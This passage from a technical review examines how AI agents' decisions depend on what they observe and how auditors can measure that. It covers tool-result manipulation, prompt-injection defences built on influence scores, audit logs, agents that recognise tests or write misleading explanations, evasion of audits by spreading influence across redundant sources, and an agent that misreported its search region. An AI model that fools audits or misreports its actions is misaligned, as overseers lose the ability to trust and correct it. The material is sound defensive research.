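In template collapse, an agent's reasoning (Z) still varies within a single context (X), but it almost stops depending on what that context is. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) stays high while the mutual information I(X;Z) falls towards zero, so a developer who monitors only H(Z | X) would miss the collapse.

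Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information with a matching test. They take P contexts from a training batch and the reasoning texts the model wrote for each. They then use the model to compute how likely each text is in each of the P contexts. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that are most likely in the context they came from. If the reasoning doesn't depend on its context, accuracy falls to the chance level of 1/P, which is 12.5% for eight contexts and about 1.6% for 64.

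A second version uses the size of the difference:

score(Z) = log₂ p(Z | own context) − log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ p(Z | Xⱼ) ]

With eight contexts, a text that is equally likely in all of them scores 0 bits, and one that is 1,000 times as likely in its own context as in each of the others scores 2.99 bits. The score can't exceed log₂ P, where P is the number of contexts, so the limit here is 3 bits. A small batch can therefore show a lack of dependence but can't distinguish strong from very strong dependence. The published version also divides the score by the length of the text.

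This test measures a causal effect, because the model sees only its context and the test changes that context. But it changes the whole context at once, including the instruction and the agent's earlier text, so a high score could simply mean that the reasoning fits the user's request. The test also scores only the reasoning text, not the action. An agent with template-like reasoning could still use the stock level when it writes its tool call, and an agent with specific reasoning could still act against that reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi, for example, found that models tried to move files they knew were locked.

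Wang and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks. During training, the estimated mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy remained high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.14 to −0.11 for the entropy measures.

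They attribute the collapse to tasks on which all of the agent's attempts earn similar rewards. These tasks don't show which reasoning worked, while other parts of the training objective keep pushing the reasoning in the same direction regardless of the input. They tested a remedy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

| Training data kept | Success rate | Estimated dependence of reasoning on context |
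|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Tasks with varied rewards | 23.6% | 1.80 |
| Every task, but only its best and worst attempts | 16.8% | 0.20 |

In the last row, keeping only the best and worst attempts improved the success rate even though the estimated dependence fell sharply, so the estimate is a limited guide to performance.

### Memory entries that went unused

Newer models can also leave relevant text unused. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified by an agent built on gpt-6-luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. Three memory systems supplied the agent with text while it worked. Mem0 and TencentDB Agent Memory stored notes from the agent's own earlier attempts, which count as internal state in this report. MemGovern supplied cards distilled from GitHub discussions and software fixes, which count as observations.

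A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the recorded runs and the reference solutions. It judged whether each memory entry was relevant and whether the agent had used it, either by acting on it, mentioning it or opening a fuller version of it. On average, 71.5–98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system. The agent didn't use 51–80% of the relevant entries. Repetition explains only part of this lack of use, since 48–59% of the unused relevant entries in MemGovern and Mem0, and 90% in TencentDB, were new to the agent.

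These figures describe visible use and may overstate how many entries had no effect. Nobody tested an entry's effect by removing it and re-running the task. The judge credited an entry only when it could link a specific detail to the agent's behaviour, so an entry that influenced the agent without leaving a trace would count as unused. This is a particular problem for TencentDB, which inserts general working principles into every model call. These principles apply to every task, but an agent that follows them may behave like any competent agent, so the judge may miss their influence.

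The opposite error is also possible, because the agent might have taken the same action without the entry. The judge compared each action with the agent's earlier plans and context to reduce this risk, but only a re-run without the entry could show whether the action depended on it.

The agent acted on 714 memory entries. The judge rated 421 of them as helpful, 16 as harmful, and the rest as having no effect or an unclear one. In 51.8% of cases, the agent first acted on an entry at a later step than the one where it first received it, so a test of only the next action would have missed that use. With every memory system, the agent's success rate stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the 73.0% it achieved without memory. The success rate therefore gave almost no indication of which memories the agent used.

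### When misleading results are worse than none

Other experiments have found agents that depend too much on what their tools return. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's prompt, tools and settings fixed and changed only the results of its tool calls, which were faithful, misleading or absent. When the results were absent, the agent continued in the same loop but had to rely on what it already knew.

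Most of the tests used search, either on HotpotQA or on FEVER, where the task is to judge whether a claim is true. In the main misleading condition, every search returned a passage from the wrong page. The researchers also tested agents with a calculator that returned wrong numbers for mathematics problems.

| Model and task | Faithful results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
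| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FEVER | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

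In every row, the agent scored lower with misleading results than with no results. Qwen's score on HotpotQA was 22.5 points higher with faithful results than with none, and 17.6 points lower with misleading ones. A test that compared only faithful and misleading results would have found a 40.1-point difference, but could not have shown that nearly half of it was harm from the misleading results.

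A low score doesn't prove that the agent believed the misleading text. With misleading HotpotQA results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, which suggests that it often kept searching until it ran out of steps. The FEVER scores are also lower than random guessing would produce, so the agents probably often gave no valid verdict or decided that they lacked evidence. The search results still strongly affected what the agents did, but part of the drop in scores may have come from agents not knowing when to stop searching.

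The calculator test is clearer evidence that an agent relied on false values. When the researchers changed whole-number results by roughly 10%, Qwen's accuracy fell to 14%. It could solve 52% of the problems without the calculator, so it must have been able to solve many of the ones it got wrong.

Misdirected searches did less harm when the agent could find better evidence later. When only Qwen's first search was misdirected and later ones worked normally, it scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, close to its usual 44.8. This fits the earlier finding in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* that agents usually recover from a single altered result. When every search returned a page on a related but wrong topic, Qwen scored 9.5.

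Hedging was a poor sign of caution. Qwen was more likely to fail when the text around its first search contained more hedging. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable produced only modest gains. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating each query and rejecting inconsistent results. This could help Qwen but harmed Llama, which rarely answered correctly without evidence, so reducing an agent's dependence on its tools helps only if the agent has something better to rely on.

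### What agreement with a tool shows

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents built on small language models a tool that uses a citation network to predict which of 40 subjects a research paper belongs to. The tool was a graph neural network, a program trained to classify items using their links to other items. Each agent could read the paper's title and abstract, and was prompted to consult tools before answering.

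An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as the tool 97.6–99.2% of the time. The researchers divided the papers by how many of their linked papers shared the same subject.

| Linked papers with the same subject | Tool correct | Agent correct without tools | Agent correct with tool | Agreement with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 16% | 29% | 97.6% |
| 30% to under 70% | 44% | 20% | 44% | 97.6% |
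| 70% or more | 71% | 42% | 71% | 99.2% |

High agreement alone is weak evidence that an agent's decisions causally depend on a tool, because the two will also agree when each independently finds the right answer. In a second test, on Wikipedia articles, the tool was 96% accurate on one group of cases, and the agent agreed with it on all of them. An equally accurate agent that never saw the tool's output would have agreed with it at least 92% of the time.

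For the research papers, the agent is much less likely to have agreed with the tool independently. In the hardest group, the tool was wrong 70% of the time, and the agent nearly always gave the same wrong subject as the tool. Agents without tools gave the same answer as agents with the tool only 17–37% of the time. Access to the tool therefore raised agreement with its predictions by roughly 60 to 80 percentage points.

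This comparison is the study's best evidence of dependence, but it isn't a clean intervention because the agent without tools had a different prompt and both agents' answers involved random sampling. Wang and Vemuri also never changed the tool's prediction, so the comparison shows only that access to the tool mattered, not whether the agent would have accepted any subject, including an absurd one. Replacing the predicted subject with a random one and counting how often the agent followed it would test this directly.

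The tool was more accurate than the agent's unaided answers in all three groups, so the result also doesn't show that the agent was wrong to follow it. The researchers argue that the agent passed up better options, such as looking up the subjects of linked papers, which was 81% accurate in the last group. But the agent with the graph tool could not do that lookup, which the researchers tested in a separate agent. They also built several rules for deciding when to distrust the tool. The best rule raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 53.7%, while always picking the best available answer in hindsight would have given 65.6%.

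The agent's tool calls are better evidence of uncritical use. The tool also provided a score meant to flag predictions likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent made a single call, read the predicted subject and answered.

Wang and Vemuri report that stronger models deferred more to the tool. Average agreement with it was 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 97% for the 3-billion one and 98% for the 7-billion one. With an English prompt, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B agreed with the same tool only 53% and 60% of the time, compared with 98% for Qwen 7B. Their lower dependence was a sign of worse judgement in this task, since their accuracy was 32% and 36%, against 49% for the tool.

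### Why one number per agent misleads

The studies of planted solutions and false tool results tested different kinds of observation, so their seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. The agents that followed their tools too closely had asked for the results and expected them to contain the answer, while the agents that ignored planted solutions were looking for something else when the solution appeared. An agent could therefore accept a false search result and overlook a useful file in the same run.

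Expectation is a plausible explanation, but none of these experiments varied it while keeping everything else the same. The experiments with false results and the graph tool mostly used Qwen2.5 models, while those with planted solutions used newer and larger ones. The memory study also complicates the explanation, because the agent decided when to search MemGovern's cards but still didn't use more than half of the relevant ones.

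A direct test would give the same agent the same fact in two ways. The paper-ordering agent could receive "12 reams in stock" as the answer to a stock query in one run and as an extra line in a delivery report in another. If it placed an order only in the first run, the likely cause would be that it was expecting a stock figure there.

The results for gpt-oss-120b show why a single score describes an agent poorly. At high reasoning effort and with the same command-line tool, its use of discovered solutions ranged from 46% on Terminal-Bench to 0.5% on AppWorld. The average across the three benchmarks, 21%, doesn't describe its behaviour on any of them.

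An average also depends on the mix of observations in the test. Suppose an agent acts on 98% of the results it requests and 1% of the useful facts it comes across by chance. Its overall dependence is 88% if requested results make up 90% of the test observations, but 49.5% if they make up half. Separate scores for requested and unexpected observations would avoid this problem, provided each is reported with the task, tools and reasoning settings used.

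The age of the models limits how far these findings apply to current agents. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and the tested version of GPT-4o date from 2024, and gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning date from 2025. The only 2026 model, gpt-6-luna, appears in the memory study, which didn't alter what the agent received. The evidence that misleading results can be worse than no results comes only from 2024 models, all of which except GPT-4o had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

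## What a dependence score can prove in an audit

Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number, so the agent has to look it up. An auditor reviewing the payment may ask what influenced it, whether that source was allowed to influence it, and whether the payment was right. A dependence score addresses only the first question. The table shows how the answers to the other two can vary.

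| Where the agent found the account number | Permission to supply it | Correct payment |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's directory lists Alice's current account | Yes | Yes |
| The bank's directory lists an account Alice has closed | Yes | No |
| A stranger's email gives Alice's current account | No | Yes |
| A stranger's email gives Mallory's account | No | No |

An agent that copies whatever account number it finds could get the same dependence score in all four cases. The auditor also needs a rule about which sources may supply account numbers to judge whether the agent was allowed to use the number, and needs to know Alice's real account to judge whether the number was correct.

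A benchmark's success check doesn't show whether an action was permitted either. *Influence Is Not Authority* reports 420 live runs. In 18 of them, the success check disagreed with a check of whether the agent had achieved the sensitive effect the user authorised. Thirteen runs passed the success check although the authorised effect was missing, and five failed it although the effect was present.

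### The same action with a different source

The main experiment in *Influence Is Not Authority* tested whether a leave-one-out score can distinguish permitted influence from an attack. It used 24 cases, six each for bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and adding people to a Slack workspace. Each case had two versions with the same authorised action and the same arguments. A value the action needed, such as the account number, came from the user's request in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other.

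The score follows the method of *CausalArmor* and compares how much the request and the tool result each support the action:

margin = normalised LOO(user's request) − normalised LOO(tool result)

A lower margin looks more like an attack. The researchers also scored an unauthorised action of the same type, such as a transfer to Mallory, and compared it with the authorised action that relied on the tool.

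| | Scored by Llama 3.3 70B | Scored by Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift when the value moves from user to tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases that shift towards the attack region | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average difference when the action is unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action looks more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which moving the value has the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

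Moving the value was harmless, yet on average it shifted the score about twice as far as replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. With Llama, support from the user's request fell by 0.43 and support from the tool rose by 0.75, for a total shift of 1.18. The moved value accounted for 99.7% of the shift with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. The score therefore correctly tracked where the information came from, but it doesn't measure whether an action is authorised.

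The same pattern appeared in ordinary benchmark tasks without an attacker. Among 29 sensitive decisions, the user's request dominated 75% of the time when the user had supplied the necessary value and 17% of the time when the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for this difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

No threshold cleanly separated the authorised actions from the unauthorised ones.

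| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, default | 30 of 48 (63%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Llama, set to avoid all false alarms | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Gemma, default | 35 of 48 (73%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |
| Gemma, set to avoid all false alarms | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

Influence scores still respond to attacks. Unauthorised actions scored lower on average with both models, and every threshold in the table flagged more of them. A false alarm may also do little harm, because *CausalArmor* responds by rewriting the tool result and letting the agent choose again, so a legitimate payment can still go ahead. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed defence activated 18 times, and each rewrite took about 2.4 seconds. The check did not show that any task failed as a result. These findings support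 using the score to decide which actions need a closer look, but not to decide which are legitimate.

The experiment doesn't show how often such false alarms occur in practice, because the researchers chose cases in which a value could move between sources. They also couldn't obtain *CausalArmor*'s code, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. The unauthorised actions they scored were supplied by them, not chosen by an agent.

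### From a score to a blocked action

A defence can add other checks to an influence score. AgentWatcher, for example, uses a language model to judge influential text against written rules. It flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones when the external text was consistent with the user's request, and all 48 when the text conflicted with it. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but also reduced task success from 60% to 28%.

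*AttriGuard* blocked 113 of 240 attempts at authorised actions (47%) and 87 of 240 at unauthorised ones (36%). The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so this doesn't prove that it blocked legitimate actions more often. *AttriGuard* lets a call through without further review if the agent makes exactly the same call after the defence has rewritten the observations. The result shows that a strict check may have little overall effect if few attacks reach it.

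| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without further review | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Blocked after further review | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |

These figures describe single calls, but an agent can continue after a call is blocked. In live runs on 14 tasks with conflicting external text, *AttriGuard* reduced runs with the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. It blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and the agent then achieved the authorised result in 12 of those runs. *AttriGuard* also blocked nine authorised calls, and none of those runs ended with the authorised result.

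The researchers also found that the version they tested sometimes skipped its usual check after an earlier intervention, so 18 of 168 sensitive calls went ahead unchecked. An auditor who receives scores from a defence should therefore ask how many decisions have no score.

### Changing only the authority of a claim

Liao and colleagues also studied permission, but they kept a statement's wording fixed and changed only the label describing its source, instead of moving a needed value. In each of 450 tasks, an agent had to choose its next tool call. They added one statement to each otherwise complete context and labelled it either as a trusted current record or as an untrusted external note. The statement either supported the correct choice or named a competing one. They compared the tool or argument the model chose under the two labels.

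| Model | Choices changed, supporting statement | Choices changed, competing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| All five | 1.7% | 5.4% |

The overall 5.4% comes mostly from two models, and it is not a failure rate. A model that followed trusted statements and rejected untrusted ones could score very highly, while one that ignored the labels would score 0%. Most of the changes were improvements. When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to correct and 1.2% from correct to wrong.

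The error rates are more useful for judging whether untrusted text had too much influence. The models made errors in 6.7% of choices without the added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one. The untrusted label reduced the statement's influence but didn't remove it. These prompts included an explicit rule about which sources could determine the action. Without it, the error rate with untrusted competing statements was 14.9%. The rule also lowered errors with trusted competing statements, from 15.9% to 12.2%, so part of its benefit didn't come from rejecting untrusted text.

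An agent's dependence on bad evidence can go unnoticed when good evidence is also present. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, while an old stored preference called for four. With the complete context, Qwen3-4B chose two. After Liao and colleagues removed the user's current authorisation, it chose four, and after they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. This pattern of correct, wrong and correct choices appeared in 2.4% of such comparisons. An auditor who tested only the complete context would have missed the dependence in these cases.

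The source labels were lines of text in the prompt. Real agents receive information through tools and memory systems, and models may respond differently to those than to a written label. The tasks also deliberately mixed permitted and forbidden evidence, so the rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in deployment. Deciding what counts as forbidden also requires judgement. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the original labels in 79% of cases.

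### What a log can establish

A log can show that the directory returned Alice's account number and that the agent later sent money to that account, but not whether the payment depended on the lookup. The agent may already have had the number in its memory.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose limiting each claim in an investigation to what its evidence can support.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
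|---|---|
| An account that fits the log | A hypothesis |
| A sealed log with checks for altered and missing entries | A description of what the log recorded |
| The same log plus replays with stated uncertainty | A claim about what caused the outcome |
| The same, confirmed by independent records from other organisations | A claim that names a responsible party |

Nobody has yet tested the *HANSARD* design as a working system, but its distinction between altered and missing entries matters for any audit. A digital signature can show that nobody changed an entry after it was written, but not whether someone left an entry out. Numbering the entries in sequence makes a gap visible, provided the information passed through a channel that the system records. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent traces found no description of such protection against tampering among the observability and provenance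 systems it compared.

The survey also distinguishes between information that influences a decision and information that supports it. A false memory record can cause a payment without justifying it, and a reliable document can justify a payment that the agent would have made anyway. A log can directly establish a causal link only in special cases, such as when the harness is programmed to start a step whenever a particular event occurs.

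Reading logs is also an unreliable way to find causes. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, where the best language-model judges identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%.

An experiment can show that something caused a harm without showing that it was at fault. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful command only if it receives a message from an innocent colleague. A replay without the message prevents the harm, so it correctly identifies the message as a cause. Likewise, if someone built an agent to leak customer data whenever a stock reading arrived, the leak would depend completely on the reading, but the stock tool would have done nothing wrong. *Audita* therefore reports fault only when a participant broke a rule and affected the outcome.

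### Reasons and behaviour that fit several explanations

Auditors may also want to know why an agent acted. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) argues that saved state generally can't supply a faithful record of the agent's reasons. In its example, an agent investigating a database failure checks whether a network listener is running. In one run it does this because it is working through the system layer by layer, and in another because it has noticed the code "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls and the saved state at that step are identical in both runs.

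Vispute and Kadam assume that the saved material includes everything the model wrote, which may include its reasons. They argue only that those reasons can't be recovered reliably in a form that allows comparison across thousands of runs, not that recovering them is impossible. Their solution is to make the agent record its intention, observation and conclusion at every step.

They acknowledge that these records are still the agent's own account. They add independent logging of tool calls, which can expose some false statements about what the agent did but doesn't show why it did it. In one deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn.

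An analyst could use an intervention to distinguish the two database runs without relying on the agent's account. If the analyst removes the code "TNS" from the error message and the agent still checks the listener at that point, the code probably wasn't the reason. If the agent checks something else, the code probably influenced its choice. This gives the auditor evidence about one possible reason, but not a full explanation.

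Even extensive records of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict its future choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, ICML 2025) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments, A and B. The agent has learned their exact effects on its usual patients and always chooses the treatment it expects to work better. It then encounters patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The table shows the rates of good outcomes under two internal models that fit all the earlier records.

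| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. More records from the usual patients wouldn't distinguish the models, because both predict the same results for those patients.

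The records still provide some information. They imply that, in the agent's model, B's advantage over A for the new patients is between −40 and +80 percentage points. In the simplest case, an observer can rule out a treatment x if another treatment y satisfies:

P(z, good outcome | y) + P(z, bad outcome | x) > 1

Here z is the new blood pressure level, and the probabilities come from records of usual patients given each treatment. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out A and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out B, and both are too low. Both terms in each sum require the patient to have blood pressure z, so the sum can exceed 1 only if z was already common. Prediction is therefore easiest when the new situation resembles the old one. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows something has changed but nobody specifies how, an observer can't rule out any decision.

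These results make the observer's job easier by assuming that the agent behaves as if it has a consistent causal model, chooses optimally according to that model and has learned the true effects of its actions. If the agent's beliefs can be slightly wrong, the range for B's advantage in the paper's example widens to between −55 and +88 points. No record of behaviour can rule out that the agent considers its decisions fair, in the sense that the outcome would have been the same for someone from another group.

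*General agents contain world models* (2025) is compatible with this result, although it seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an analyst can extract this model from the agent's policy. The policy includes what the agent would do if given other goals, which a log of its past actions doesn't record. Both results favour testing an agent over only watching it. For example, an auditor can give the medical agent some patients with fixed blood pressure and observe which treatment it chooses.

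A dependence score may not predict how an agent will respond to changes or contexts the auditor didn't test. If an agent responds correctly when an auditor changes a stock reading from 12 to 80, the auditor has learned how it handles that change in the contexts tested. The agent might behave differently if the reading were missing, or if the company added a second warehouse.

### Threats to validity

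**A different scoring model.** A substitute model, such as Gemma in *CausalArmor*, may detect a large effect but get its size wrong. The two scoring models in *Influence Is Not Authority* gave the same direction of shift in every case, but often differed on whether the shift was larger than the effect of an unauthorised action. An auditor can check a substitute's result against repeated calls to the real agent.

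Removing information can create an unnatural input that leaves the agent with a question that has no clear answer. After Liao and colleagues had removed one piece of valid evidence, also removing the forbidden evidence changed 24.6% of choices. With a stricter test, which required the choice to be correct both with everything present and with the forbidden evidence gone, they found a problem in only 2.4%. The interaction between forbidden evidence and other information was stronger than expected by chance when they averaged over many incomplete contexts, but not when the context was nearly complete. An auditor who tests heavily reduced contexts may therefore find a dependence that hardly matters in normal use.

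**Recognising a test.** A model may detect that an altered context is artificial and behave more carefully than usual. Sardianos and colleagues allow for agents that expect an investigation and write misleading explanations for their actions, but don't measure how often this happens. An auditor can look for signs of test recognition by comparing live decisions with unaltered replays. If an agent orders paper in 90% of live cases but only 70% of replays of the same contexts, something about the replays differs from normal use. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but the agent may still have recognised only the altered contexts.

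Providers can update a hosted model without announcing it, so a replay may test a different model from the one that made the decision. Sardianos and colleagues recommend withholding causal claims when an update makes the replay invalid. For an exact replay, Du and Chen require fixed weights and a server that runs one request at a time. For hosted models, they accept only statistical evidence, reported with a measure of how closely the replay followed the original run.

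**Deliberate redundancy.** Someone who expects an audit can spread an influence over several sources so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Sardianos and colleagues propose a measure that can reveal this when several agents share responsibility for harm. If v is the fall in the probability of harm after removing one or more agents, the measure is:

ρ = [v(all) − Σ v(each alone)] / v(all)

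The same calculation works for observations. If an attacker puts a false account number on all three web pages in the earlier majority example, ρ is 1. If instead removing either of two separate pages would have prevented the payment, ρ would be −1. A high value doesn't prove that anyone tried to hide an influence, because Sardianos and colleagues haven't calibrated the measure and redundancy is often innocent, as with backup systems.

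### What a report should state

Nobody can reproduce a dependence score without knowing the choices made in measuring it. An organisation could make those choices after seeing the results and publish the most flattering score, so an auditor should set them before testing. If the report also claims that the agent's actions were permitted or correct, it should separately state the authorisation rule and the standard for a correct action.

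The example uses the earlier illustration in which replacing an observation changed 70 of 200 decisions.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What counts as an observation, an instruction and internal state | Stock readings are observations; the agent's stored notes are internal state |
| Decision set | Which decisions the auditor tested, how they chose them and which have no score | 200 ordering decisions, ten from each of 20 randomly chosen runs; none without a score |
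| Alteration | What changed, and to which values | A reading on the other side of the ordering threshold replaced the original |
| What stayed fixed | Whether later steps could change, and whether the environment changed too | The rest of the context stayed fixed, so the result is a direct effect |
| Noise floor | How often decisions changed with nothing altered | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Sample size | The number of decisions, runs and repeats, with an interval that allows for related decisions | One call per decision in each condition; an excess of 27 points, with an interval of 14 to 40 |
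| Rule for sharing credit | How the report divides credit between sources, and how it groups them | No division; the auditor tested one reading at a time |
| Model version | The agent's model, any separate scoring model, the harness, the settings and the test dates | The exact version of each, with no separate scoring model |
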